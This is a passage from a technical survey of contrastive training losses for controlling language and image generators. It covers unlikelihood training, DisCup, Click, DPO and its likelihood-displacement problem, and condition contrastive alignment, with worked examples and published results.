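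These percentages measure each aspect separately, but the user wants both at once. For negative texts under joint training, the share with both the right sentiment and the right topic could be anywhere from 58% to 77%. Lorandi and Belz therefore object to averaging the two scores, and count only texts in which both aspects are correct.

*A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) added a third aspect, the absence of toxicity. Contrastive prefixes averaged 77.2% over the three aspects with separate training and 81.3% with joint training. Gu and colleagues argue that a prefix moves the model towards the most typical texts for its value, and that combining prefixes moves it to a point between those texts, which may not suit either value. A typical positive review is about a film and a typical sports text is a match report, but a positive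 text about sports may resemble neither. L_d does not solve this, because both sentiment prefixes keep their film vocabulary. Gu and colleagues instead search directly for text representations close to examples of every wanted value. Ma and colleagues report 87.0% for this approach and 86.5% for their own, which subtracts a general prefix for each aspect and can add a new aspect without retraining the others.

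Combinations that never occurred in training are harder still. When training in the 2024 benchmark included every combination but one, accuracy on the missing combination was 80.4% for contrastive prefixes and 75.1% for the CTRL-style model. In the hardest test, training included only enough combinations for each attribute value to appear at least once. Accuracy on new combinations fell to 57.6% for contrastive prefixes and 65.9% for the CTRL-style model, although the prefixes were still slightly ahead on combinations seen in training.

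L_d may be partly responsible. If all the positive training texts are by men and all the negative ones by women, a model can raise the posterior through signs of the writer's gender as easily as through sentiment, and L_d rewards both. L_LM allows the same shortcut but puts less weight on separating the values. *Seen to Unseen* (2023) describes a loss for dialogue meant to prevent this. It has the same form as L_d, but it compares the correct combination of values with invented combinations that differ in at least one value. A positive text by a man would then also have to be less likely under "positive, woman" and "negative, man" than under "positive, man". In the hardest test, this method scored 59.3% on new combinations, a little above contrastive prefixes but below the model trained without any contrastive loss.

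## DisCup, Click and DPO: contrasting wanted and unwanted texts

L_d does not discourage content that all the attribute values share, such as the film vocabulary in the sentiment prefixes. A contrast between wanted and unwanted texts or tokens can discourage such content, but a rule, a classifier or a person first has to decide which texts or tokens are wanted.

### Unlikelihood training

The simplest approach is to penalise the probability of an unwanted token directly. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, did this to stop language models from repeating themselves. A model that always picks the most probable next word often ends up in a loop, and one of their examples lists the word "Portuguese" dozens of times in a row. With x_<t for the words before position t, and C for a set of unwanted words, the loss at each step is

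L_t = −log p(x_t | x_<t) − α Σ_c∈C log(1 − p(c | x_<t))

In the basic version, C contains every word that has already appeared in the text, except the correct next one.

The probabilities of all words add up to 1, so lowering the unwanted word's probability raises the total probability of the others. Suppose there are only three words and α is 1. The table shows how strongly one training step pushes each word's score, which the model uses to compute that word's probability.

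| Word | Probability | Push from likelihood alone | Push with the unlikelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.05 | +0.95 | +1.15 |
| Unwanted | 0.80 | −0.80 | −1.60 |
| Other | 0.15 | −0.15 | +0.45 |

The unlikelihood term pushes the unwanted word down by 0.80 and divides an equal upward push among the other words in proportion to their current probability. Three quarters of that upward push goes to a word that the training data does not mark as wanted. Because the loss penalizes unwanted words without specifying replacements, it relies on the likelihood term and on what the model has already learned.

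Welleck and colleagues also applied the penalty to the model's own writing. The model continued a 50-word passage with 100 more words, and the loss penalised each word that belonged to a repeated sequence. The table gives results on Wikipedia articles when the model always picks the most probable word.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 25.6 |
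| Unlikelihood on the training text | 28.3% | 26.9 |
| Unlikelihood on the model's own text | 13.7% | 25.4 |
| Both | 5.8% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | – |

Repetition fell almost eightfold, while perplexity hardly changed. In a separate comparison, crowdworkers found that 82% of the time, the model trained with both penalties wrote more natural continuations than the baseline. Other researchers later tried unlikelihood training during pretraining, but plain conditional training did better.

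### DisCup: sorting the candidates for the next token

A simple rule can detect a repeated word, but whether a word makes a sentence positive depends on the words around it. *DisCup* (Zhang and Song, 2022) therefore uses a classifier to judge this. The method trains a control prompt, which consists of about ten vectors placed before the input of a frozen GPT-2-large. Unlike a prefix, which adds vectors at every layer, a control prompt adds them only at the input.

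Zhang and Song mainly objected that existing control prompts absorb the style of their training corpus. They trained a positive and a negative prompt with L_LM on sentences from film reviews, then had GPT-2 continue openings from general web pages. With the positive prompt, 69.6% of the texts contained at least one of ten film words, such as "movie" or "director". One opening was about doctors who treat underserved patients, and its continuation described such patients as not well represented elsewhere in the film.

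DisCup still uses the reviews as context, but the control prompt no longer learns to predict their next word:

1. The frozen GPT-2, without the control prompt, reads the beginning of a review and lists its k most probable next tokens.
2. A classifier reads the same words with each candidate token c attached, and estimates the probability d(c) that the text has the wanted attribute value.
3. A softmax turns these estimates into weights s(c) = exp(d(c)/τ) / Σ_c' exp(d(c')/τ). The same formula applied to 1 − d(c) gives a second set of weights, s'(c).
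4. A training step changes the control prompt to reduce the loss

L = −Σ_c s(c) log p(c | x_<t, y) − Σ_c s'(c) log(1 − p(c | x_<t, y))

The first sum raises the probability of tokens that suit the attribute, and the second is an unlikelihood term for those that don't. The temperature τ is small, so the weights are very uneven. With τ = 0.01, the setting for negative sentiment, a candidate with d = 0.90 gets about 7.4 (e²) times the weight of one with d = 0.88.

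The weights don't depend on a candidate's probability under GPT-2, as long as it is on the list of k candidates. A longer list is therefore more likely to include a token that strongly matches the sentiment but fits the sentence poorly. Zhang and Song found that a larger k improved control but raised perplexity. They chose 70 candidates for positive sentiment and 110 for negative.

Unlike GeDi, DisCup reweights the candidates during training, so generation stays fast. DisCup took 0.94 seconds to generate 20 tokens, compared with 0.78 for GPT-2-large alone and 1.86 with GeDi.

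Each cell in the table below gives the result for positive sentiment, then for negative. An opposing opening is one that GPT-2 would normally continue with the opposite of the target sentiment.

| Method | Right sentiment, neutral opening | Right sentiment, opposing opening | Texts with film words | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control prompt trained with L_LM | 78.1%, 73.2% | 40.9%, 49.3% | 69.6%, 56.6% | 38, 40 |
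| DisCup without the unlikelihood term | 91.6%, 90.6% | 49.9%, 60.8% | 3.9%, 3.5% | 44, 37 |
| DisCup | 95.0%, 93.6% | 65.0%, 68.8% | 3.2%, 3.0% | 49, 46 |
| Classifier used during generation | 96.9%, 98.8% | 56.0%, 66.8% | 1.8%, 1.3% | 229, 266 |
| GeDi | 86.0%, 91.3% | 26.8%, 60.4% | 3.1%, 4.1% | 124, 139 |

The film words almost disappear even without the unlikelihood term, so it was the new targets that kept the model from absorbing the reviews' style. These targets come from GPT-2's own predictions, not from the reviews. The unlikelihood term improved control by about 3 points after neutral openings, and by 15 and 8 points after opposing ones. The larger gains after opposing openings are plausible because many of GPT-2's likely continuations of a gloomy opening are gloomy too, which gives the penalty more to suppress. The term also raised perplexity by 10% for positive texts and 24%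 for negative ones.

On a second task, avoiding toxic language, the unlikelihood term made almost no difference. The average toxicity score was 0.066 with DisCup's first sum alone and 0.064 with the unlikelihood term added. With a control prompt trained on L_LM, it was 0.108.

The first three rows can be compared fairly in one important respect, because Zhang and Song sampled from the ten most probable tokens for all three. GeDi's texts came from an earlier study with its own settings, and perplexity depends heavily on these settings. When DisCup sampled from 50 tokens instead of ten, its perplexity rose from 48 to 92.5, which removes much of its advantage over GeDi.

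Ma and colleagues' focused prefix tuning also counters absorbed style, by subtracting the predictions of a general prefix while the model writes. This works only if the general prefix has absorbed the style too. When they subtracted the predictions of plain GPT-2 instead, the share of texts with the right sentiment fell from 80.3% to 67.9%, and the share with the film-review marker rose from 84.8% to 90.0%. Focused prefix tuning doesn't need a classifier, but it makes two predictions for every token instead of DisCup's one.

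### Click: comparing whole texts

DisCup has to judge a sentence before it is finished, one token at a time. Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *CLICK*, let the model finish and then compared complete texts. For each prompt u, the model writes 20 continuations, and a classifier labels each one as wanted or unwanted. Click, as the method is usually written, then pairs every unwanted text x⁻ with a wanted text x⁺ and trains the whole model on

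L = L_LM + α max(0, γ − log p(x⁺|u) + log p(x⁻|u))

L_LM is computed on a separate set of wanted texts from the training data. The second term is the margin loss that Mao and colleagues applied to two regions of a photograph, here applied to two texts. In the dialogue experiments, γ was 20, so the term keeps increasing the probability of the wanted text relative to the unwanted one until the ratio reaches e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

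The margin applies to the text as a whole, so it does not dictate which tokens must change. Suppose the unwanted reply is "Your brother is an idiot" and the wanted one is "Your brother is an adult". The first four words have the same probability in both, so their gradients cancel exactly, leaving only the gradient from the last word. Unlikelihood training would penalise the first four words as well.

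Click ranks all 20 continuations by likelihood and pairs each unwanted one with the next wanted one below it. If texts 1, 4 and 6 are wanted and texts 2, 3 and 5 are not, the pairs are 2 with 4, 3 with 4, and 5 with 6. Text 1 is already the most likely, so its likelihood doesn't need raising. Pairing text 2 with text 6 would raise the likelihood of a continuation that the model ranks low, perhaps because it is clumsy or off topic. The model might then learn to write clumsily instead of politely.

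Zheng and colleagues tested three tasks. In the first, BlenderBot, a chatbot with 365 million parameters, replied to people trying to provoke unsafe remarks. In the second, GPT-2-large continued prompts with text of the opposite sentiment. In the third, the smallest GPT-2 had to avoid repetition. Perplexity in the last row measures how well the model predicts real text, while in the other rows it measures how well a larger model predicts the generated text.

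| Measure | L_LM only | Unlikelihood | Click | Perplexity, L_LM only → Click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an unsafe reply among 25 | 45.0% | 45.3% | 8.4% | 5.2 → 6.5 |
| Positive texts after negative openings | 43.8% | – | 85.8% | 64 → 57 |
| Negative texts after positive openings | 38.3% | – | 90.6% | 65 → 51 |
| Repeated two-token sequences | 69.2% | 24.1% | 20.2% | 24.2 → 31.8 |

Unlikelihood training reduced repetition by almost two thirds but did not improve safety, probably because a repeated token is itself the problem, whereas most words in an offensive reply are harmless. Lowering the probability of every word in such a reply therefore mostly penalizes harmless ones.

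The rule for pairing wanted and unwanted texts also affected the results. The chance of an unsafe reply was 10.5% when wanted texts were chosen at random and 20.0% when the least likely wanted text was chosen, slightly above GeDi's 18.7%. On repetition, the same two changes raised the share of repeated sequences from 20.2% to 35.0% and 46.1% respectively, although perplexity improved.

The comparison between L_LM alone and Click comes closest here to testing the effect of the contrast, but Click also learns from thousands of new texts and the classifier's labels for them. Plain training on the wanted samples might have achieved part of the gain. The classifiers that labelled the training samples for safety and sentiment were also used to evaluate the results, which favours Click over methods trained without them. But human judges also found Click's text more positive than that of DExperts,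 a method that steers with a pair of fine-tuned models, in 46% of cases and less positive in 20%, with no clear difference in fluency.

Training that contrasts a model's own samples can also be repeated with fresh samples from the trained model. Zheng and colleagues did this once with their chatbot, which cut the chance of an unsafe reply from 8.4% to 5.6% and raised perplexity from 6.5 to 7.7.

### DPO: a logistic loss with a reference model

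Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the method of contrasting texts that language model developers have adopted most widely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to replace a longer procedure, in which one model learns to score answers as people would and reinforcement learning then trains a second model to write high-scoring answers. That procedure maximises the average score, or reward, r(u, x), minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, which measures how far the second model's predictions have moved from the reference model's. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the second model from just before reinforcement learning.

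This problem has an exact solution:

p(x|u) = p_ref(x|u) exp( r(u, x) / β ) / Z(u)

Z(u) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is far too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives

r(u, x) = β log [ p(x|u) / p_ref(x|u) ] + β log Z(u)

A standard model of choice, due to Bradley and Terry, sets the probability that a person prefers x⁺ to x⁻ at σ(r(u, x⁺) − r(u, x⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Both texts answer the same prompt, so Z(u) cancels in the subtraction. The negative logarithm of what remains is the loss:

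L_DPO = −log σ( β log [ p(x⁺|u) / p_ref(x⁺|u) ] − β log [ p(x⁻|u) / p_ref(x⁻|u) ] )

For an aspect with two equally common values, L_d has almost the same form:

L_d = −log σ( log p(x|y) − log p(x|y') )

Both are logistic losses on a difference of log-likelihoods, so DPO's gradient also shrinks as the difference grows. The gradient is weighted by β times the probability, under the model's implied rewards, that the unwanted text is preferred to the wanted one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

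L_d compares likelihoods of the same text, so the effects of its length and common words largely cancel. They don't cancel between two different texts, so DPO measures each text's likelihood relative to its likelihood under a reference model. The table shows an invented example with β = 0.1, in which the wanted text is longer and therefore less likely before training.

| Model | log p(x⁺\|u) | log p(x⁻\|u) | L_DPO |
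|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −60 | −40 | 0.69 |
| Outcome A | −58 | −48 | 0.31 |
| Outcome B | −70 | −80 | 0.05 |

In outcome A, the unwanted text is still e¹⁰ times as likely as the wanted one, but the loss has more than halved because the difference has moved 10 nats toward the wanted text. Without a reference model, training would have to overcome the full initial gap of 20 nats, most of which may be due only to length.

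Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on sentiment. To build training pairs, they had GPT-2-large continue the openings of film reviews and used a classifier to pick the more positive of two continuations. Over 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO produced the most positive text for any given distance from the reference model. It even beat reinforcement learning that had direct access to the classifier's scores.

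The second test, on summaries of forum posts, shows more clearly what the contrast added. Plain training on the preferred summaries alone did not significantly improve on the starting model. DPO also used the rejected summaries, and GPT-4 judged its output better than human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning. The benefit therefore came from the comparison, not simply from more good summaries. Later researchers adapted such losses to steering vectors.

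### When the wanted text becomes less likely

Outcome B in the table has by far the lowest loss, yet the wanted text is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times less likely than before training. L_DPO depends only on the difference between the two texts' changes in log-likelihood, so both can become less likely as long as the unwanted one falls further. L_d similarly does not constrain a text's overall likelihood.

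Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They consider it benign if the lost probability goes to equally good answers and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. They reproduced it in a very simple setting, where a model outputs a single token to indicate whether it agrees with a statement, and DPO trains it on that one prompt to prefer one token to another.

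When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over repeated runs. This was harmless because the probability moved to other spellings of "Yes", such as "yes". When OLMo-1B, a smaller open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. The reversal was temporary, since most of the probability had moved to lower-case "no" by step 25, but stopping training early would have produced a model that gave the opposite answer.

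The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. It summarises the context in a hidden vector, and every token has a vector of its own. A token's score is the dot product of the two. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", a training step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose, for illustration, that each vector has only two numbers:

| Token | Vector | Change in score after a step in the direction (1, 1) |
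|---|---|---|
| No (wanted) | (−2, 1) | −1 |
| Never (unwanted) | (−3, 0) | −3 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +3 |

Subtracting the vector for "Never", (−3, 0), from the vector for "No", (−2, 1), gives the direction (1, 1). A step of (1, 1) widens the gap between the two words' scores by 2, as the loss requires, but lowers both scores. Both vectors have a large negative first number, so moving away from "Never" also moves away from "No" and towards "Yes". Training also adjusts the token vectors, which helps "No", but this may not be enough when the words are very similar.

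For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden vectors. With H⁺ for the sum of these vectors over the wanted answer and H⁻ for the sum over the unwanted one, the score is

H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher a group's scores, the more probability the wanted answers lost, but in the lowest-scoring groups the wanted answers gained probability. An earlier proposed measure, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict the effect.

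This effect can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers the model had written. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Making the unwanted refusal less likely also made the preferred one less likely, and the model complied more often instead, much as "Yes" had replaced "No".

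### Remedies for likelihood displacement

One remedy is to choose better pairs. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores (adjusted for length), the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer, written by a variety of other models, also avoided the problem. This fits the explanation, but in Click, close pairs worked better. Click matched texts by their likelihood, though, and always paired a wanted text with an unwanted one, so its pairs could be equally fluent and still differ in the attribute, unlike two refusals, which differ in little that matters.

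Another remedy is to add L_LM on the wanted text, just as the w_1 L_LM term is used alongside L_d. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, instead hold the combined probability of the two texts steady. They add the penalty

λ ( log [ ( p(x⁺|u) + p(x⁻|u) ) / ( p_ref(x⁺|u) + p_ref(x⁻|u) ) ] )²

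and use length-normalised probabilities, so that long answers do not swamp it. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference model gives 0.3 to the wanted one, 0.4 to the unwanted one and 0.3 to a third that never appears in training. If training changes the first two to 0.5 and 0.2, their sum stays at 0.7 and the penalty is zero. If they fall to 0.2 and 0.1, the third answer rises to 0.7 and the penalty is 0.72λ. With the sum fixed, the only way to widen the gap is to raise the wanted answer.

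Im and colleagues compared this method, N-DPO, with DPO, DPO plus L_LM, and DPOP, a DPO variant that also raises the probability of the wanted text. Each cell below gives the length-adjusted percentage of answers that an AI judge preferred to GPT-4's, then the average change in points on seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
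|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.2% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 21.7%, −3.3 | 23.7%, −2.8 | 9.0%, −1.6 |
| DPO with L_LM | 4.1%, +0.5 | 20.1%, +3.9 | 2.7%, −4.9 |
| DPOP | 15.9%, +1.4 | 18.2%, +0.8 | 4.4%, +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.0%, +3.0 | 25.5%, −1.0 | 9.9%, +0.7 |

N-DPO produced the best answers with all three models and lowered their test scores less than DPO did. Adding L_LM made two of the three models write worse than before any preference training, possibly because it pulls the model towards the exact wording of the answers in the dataset. The penalty was less reliable with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that has no reference model. With SimPO, it slightly lowered the quality of Llama's answers, and it improved OLMo's answers but lowered its test scores by about 4 points.

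The same work helps explain why DPO often improves answers while making the preferred ones less likely. In Llama, the log-probability of most tokens changed by less than 2.5 nats in either direction, but the token that fell most in each answer typically dropped by around 10. A few tokens account for much of the fall, and the rest of the answer remains about as likely as before. N-DPO mainly reduced these extreme drops.

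Displacement does more harm where few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO worsened performance in mathematics and reasoning, where probability lost by a correct solution is likely to go to a wrong one. It proposes handling pairs that the model can barely tell apart separately from the rest. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall in likelihood on test examples, so the problem is not confined to the training data.

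Other recent remedies change the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. *ACPO* (2026), a method for models that process images as well as text, no longer pushes equally on the two answers. With standard DPO, the implied reward of the preferred answer rose briefly and then declined. ACPO kept it fairly steady and put most of the pressure on the rejected answer.

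## Condition contrastive alignment: one sample under right and wrong conditions

L_d and DPO both allow a text's overall likelihood to fall. Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment* (CCA), contrast conditions while using a reference model to hold that likelihood steady. CCA scores each training sample once under its true condition and once under a condition taken from another sample. They developed it for image generators, and all their evidence comes from images.

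These generators work much like language models. A separate network turns a picture into a sequence of discrete tokens, and a transformer learns to predict each token from the earlier ones. Here x is a picture and y is its label, one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, such as a breed of dog.

### Classifier-free guidance

Pictures sampled directly from such a model's p(x|y) tend to be poor. Most systems therefore use classifier-free guidance, which runs the model twice for every token, once with the label and once without it. If ℓ_y and ℓ are the scores of a candidate token in the two runs, the system samples from

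ℓ_guided = ℓ_y + s (ℓ_y − ℓ)

With s = 0, this is ordinary sampling. A larger s favors tokens that the label makes more likely. Developers make the run without a label possible by hiding the label on a random share of the training examples, typically 10%.

The scores are log-probabilities up to a constant, so adding them multiplies probabilities:

p_guided(x|y) ∝ p(x|y) [ p(x|y) / p(x) ]^s

The ratio in brackets is proportional to the posterior p(y|x), so this is the product that GeDi uses, with ω = 1 + s and one model supplying both factors. The formula is only approximate for a whole sequence, because guidance rescales the probabilities at every token. Running the model twice doubles the compute needed for sampling. Chen and colleagues wanted a model that produces the same distribution in one run.

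### The loss and the reference model

Suppose a classifier receives a picture and a label and has to decide whether they belong together. Half of the pairs come straight from the dataset, and the other half have shuffled labels. A given pair turns up with probability p(x, y) among the real pairs and p(x) p(y) among the shuffled ones, so the best estimate that it is real is

p(x, y) / ( p(x, y) + p(x) p(y) )

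If the classifier expresses its estimate as σ(r), where σ is the logistic function from DPO's loss, the best score is

r(x, y) = log [ p(x|y) / p(x) ]

This is the theorem behind CCA, and the result is the logarithm of the ratio that guidance needs. Chen and colleagues don't train a separate classifier. With p_θ for the model in training and the pretrained model as the reference model p_ref, they define the score as

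r(x, y) = β log [ p_θ(x|y) / p_ref(x|y) ]

and minimize

L_CCA = −log σ( r(x, y) ) − λ log σ( −r(x, y⁻) )

The wrong label y⁻ comes from shuffling the labels within a batch, so the method needs no data beyond the pretraining set. Setting the two expressions for r equal gives the distribution at which training aims:

p_θ(x|y) ∝ p_ref(x|y) [ p(x|y) / p(x) ]^(1/β)

If the reference model matches the data, this is the guided distribution with s = 1/β.

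The reference model also keeps likelihoods from drifting. Suppose β and λ are both 1, and training has made a picture e times less likely under both its right label and a wrong one, so that both scores are −1. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is still zero, so it would raise the likelihood under the right label and lower it under the wrong one with equal weights of 0.50. L_CCA has a separate term for each score, so it raises the first likelihood with weight 1 − σ(−1) = 0.73 and lowers the second with weight σ(−1) = 0.27. The surplus of 0.46 moves the picture's likelihood back towards its starting value.

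### A target sharper than the data

In the three-word language, take s = 1 and a reference model that matches real sports texts exactly.

| Word | Sports texts, p(x\|y) | All texts, p(x) | Ratio | Product | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| goal | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| market | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 1.10, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. This is the same exaggerated distribution that a guide with ω = 2 produced in the section on GeDi. A model that already matches the data will therefore move away from the data under L_CCA.

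L_d in its plain form does not sharpen the distribution, because the data's own distribution already minimizes it. Moving from the data distribution to the sharpened target raises L_d from 0.64 to 0.68 nats per word and L_LM from 0.90 to 0.94, so both losses would move the model back toward the data distribution. GeDi's sharpening came from raising likelihoods to the power α/T, whereas CCA is designed to sharpen and would still do so with unlimited data and capacity.

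With the weight λ set to 1, the best scores would require probabilities that add up to 1.10, which no model can produce. Chen and colleagues show that λ shifts the best score by −log λ, so λ = 1.1 makes the target exactly reachable in this example. Nobody can compute the right value for real images, so Chen and colleagues tune λ by experiment.

Chen and colleagues use settings far from those in the worked example. They fix β at 0.02, which corresponds to s = 50, and use λ from 50 to 1,000 for the models they tune for sampling without guidance. The guidance in their comparisons uses s of at most 3. In the three-word language, a sports model with s = 50 would write almost nothing but "goal". The distortion should be smaller on ImageNet, where most photographs clearly belong to one class. The posteriors for these photographs are all near 1, so the exponent barely changes their probabilities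 relative to each other. It mainly suppresses pictures from the pretrained model that do not clearly show the class. Even so, the formula explains the direction of the change better than its size, and Chen and colleagues found β a less predictable control than λ.

Sharpening can bring a model closer to the data if the model starts out too blurred. In *MCLR*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in steps, often produced similar layouts for different labels when they started from the same noise. They describe this as leakage, where the model's distribution for one class is a mixture of the true distribution and the average over all classes.

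Suppose half of the three-word sports model has leaked in this way, giving probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. CCA learns the ratio from real data, so with s = 0.5 its target is 0.59, 0.30 and 0.10, almost exactly the true distribution. Li and colleagues' own objective adds a multiple of p(x|y) − p(x) to the reference distribution. They prove that this removes this kind of leakage completely when the multiple matches the leak, but they expect real models' errors to be more complicated.

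### Results on images

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two families of image models, LlamaGen and VAR, for one pass over ImageNet, about 1% as much training as the models had in pretraining. The table gives results for sampling without guidance. FID measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. The inception score is higher when a classifier labels each picture confidently and the pictures cover many classes. Precision measures how realistic the pictures are, and recall measures how much of the variety of real pictures they cover.

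| Model and fine-tuning | FID | Inception score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen-L, none | 19.00 | 64.7 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| LlamaGen-L, DPO | 61.69 | 30.8 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| LlamaGen-L, unlikelihood | 12.22 | 111.6 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| LlamaGen-L, CCA | 3.43 | 288.2 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| VAR-d24, none | 6.20 | 154.3 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| VAR-d24, DPO | 7.53 | 232.6 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| VAR-d24, unlikelihood | 5.55 | 165.9 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
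| VAR-d24, CCA | 2.63 | 298.8 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

CCA greatly improved both models, but guidance was still somewhat better on the largest version of each. The 3-billion-parameter LlamaGen reached an FID of 2.69 with CCA and 2.18 with guidance, and the largest VAR reached 2.54 and 1.92.

For the DPO runs, Chen and colleagues treated correctly labeled pictures as preferred and mislabeled ones as rejected. The likelihood of the correctly labeled pictures fell throughout training, the same displacement that Razin and colleagues studied in text. Li and colleagues prove that a version of DPO that compares pictures of the right and wrong class under one label has the same optimum as CCA. The difference may therefore come from the training process rather than from DPO's goal, since L_CCA corrects a general fall in likelihood during training and DPO does not.

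Unlikelihood training helped a little when the penalty on mislabeled pictures had a weight of only 0.01 to 0.1. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the reference model is necessary. But their unlikelihood loss also lacks the logistic function, so its downward push never fades as a mislabeled picture becomes less likely. Because the comparison changes both things at once, it can't show which one matters.

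The drawback is lower recall, which fell from 0.67 to 0.52 for LlamaGen-L. Guidance has the same drawback, since raising s makes pictures clearer but less varied. Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off between FID and inception score when they varied λ. However, a user can change s for every picture, while changing λ requires another round of fine-tuning. CCA with a much smaller λ, usually 1, can also be combined with guidance. This generally gave better pictures than guidance alone, but still required two runs per token.

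Researchers have since found faster ways to train a model that needs no guidance. *Visual Generation Without Guidance* (2025) builds the guided prediction into the ordinary training loss, so its method also works for training from scratch and for models whose likelihoods are hard to compute. *SCALE* (Hur, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training step takes 1.69 times as long with CCA as with ordinary training for guidance, and 1.06 times as long with the 2025 method. But Hur and colleagues object that all such methods inherit the flaws of the guided distribution, which at high strength reduces each class to a few typical pictures. They add a contrast between the model's predictions on real pictures and on its own, and report better results than methods that only imitate guidance.

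### Would sharpening help text?

Language models usually write well without guidance, which is a reason to doubt that the gains on images would carry over to text. In *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026) investigated why image models need guidance more. When the models they tested always picked the most probable token given the prompt, the pictures were nearly a single color. The top-ranked tokens mostly repeated earlier ones, with or without a prompt. Taking the difference between the scores with and without the prompt canceled this shared preference and brought out texture. Zhou and colleagues prove for a small transformer that the preference can arise in a well-trained model because real pictures contain many plain patches. If canceling this preference accounts for most of the benefit of guidance, much of CCA's gain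 may come from correcting a problem specific to images.

Guidance does strengthen control in text, though. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) applied it to language models to keep their output from drifting away from the prompt. Pei, Yang and Klein tested the same formula in *PREADD* (2023) on OPT-6.7B, a 2022 language model. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of a film review and asked it to continue with the opposite sentiment. They specified the sentiment with an instruction such as "The following text exhibits a very positive sentiment and/or opinion", and compared ordinary prompting (s = 0) with guidance at s = 1.

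| Continuation | Right sentiment, s = 0 | Right sentiment, s = 1 | Perplexity, s = 0 | Perplexity, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, after a positive opening | 30.7% | 63.1% | 53.5 | 68.4 |
| Positive, after a negative opening | 36.5% | 62.4% | 50.9 | 67.1 |

Control nearly doubled and perplexity rose by about 30%, a trade-off similar to the one in images. When s was above 1.5, the model tended to write nonsense, because unsuitable tokens can have a high ratio even if both probabilities are tiny. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) guards against this by excluding any token to which the model assigns a low probability given the ordinary prompt.

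### One response under two instructions

Sampling with guidance does not train the model. The closest counterpart to CCA's training on text is input-output preference optimization, or IOPO, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*. Their model had to follow instructions with several constraints, such as a length, a format and a tone. They made pairs of instructions u_1 and u_2 that differ in only a few constraints, with a suitable response to each, x_1 and x_2. With r(u, x) for β log [ p_θ(x|u) / p_ref(x|u) ], the loss is

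L_IOPO = −log σ( r(u_1, x_1) + r(u_2, x_2) − r(u_1, x_2) − r(u_2, x_1) )

The terms r(u_1, x_1) and r(u_2, x_1) compare one response under two instructions, while r(u_1, x_1) and r(u_1, x_2) compare two responses to one instruction. The loss therefore combines a contrast over conditions with a contrast over texts. Anything that depends only on the instruction, or only on the response, such as its length, enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. This leaves only how well instruction and response fit each other. As in DPO, all four likelihoods can still fall together.

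Zhang and colleagues also trained with each contrast alone on the same data. The table shows the average of the eight scores they report on four instruction-following tests, one of their own and three from other groups.

| Training | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 61.3 |
| Plain training on good responses | 59.7 | 66.0 |
| DPO on ordinary preference pairs | 63.9 | 69.5 |
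| Contrast over texts alone | 65.2 | 70.6 |
| Contrast over conditions alone | 64.6 | 70.7 |
| Both (IOPO) | 66.7 | 72.0 |

Swapping the instruction worked about as well as swapping the response, and using both scored 1.3 to 2.1 points higher than using either alone. The gain over DPO comes partly from the data, since contrasting texts alone, which has the same form as DPO, also did better on the matched pairs. These pairs are hard negatives in the sense of Mao and colleagues, because a response that fits u_1 breaks only a few constraints of u_2, while CCA's shuffled labels are mostly easy negatives.

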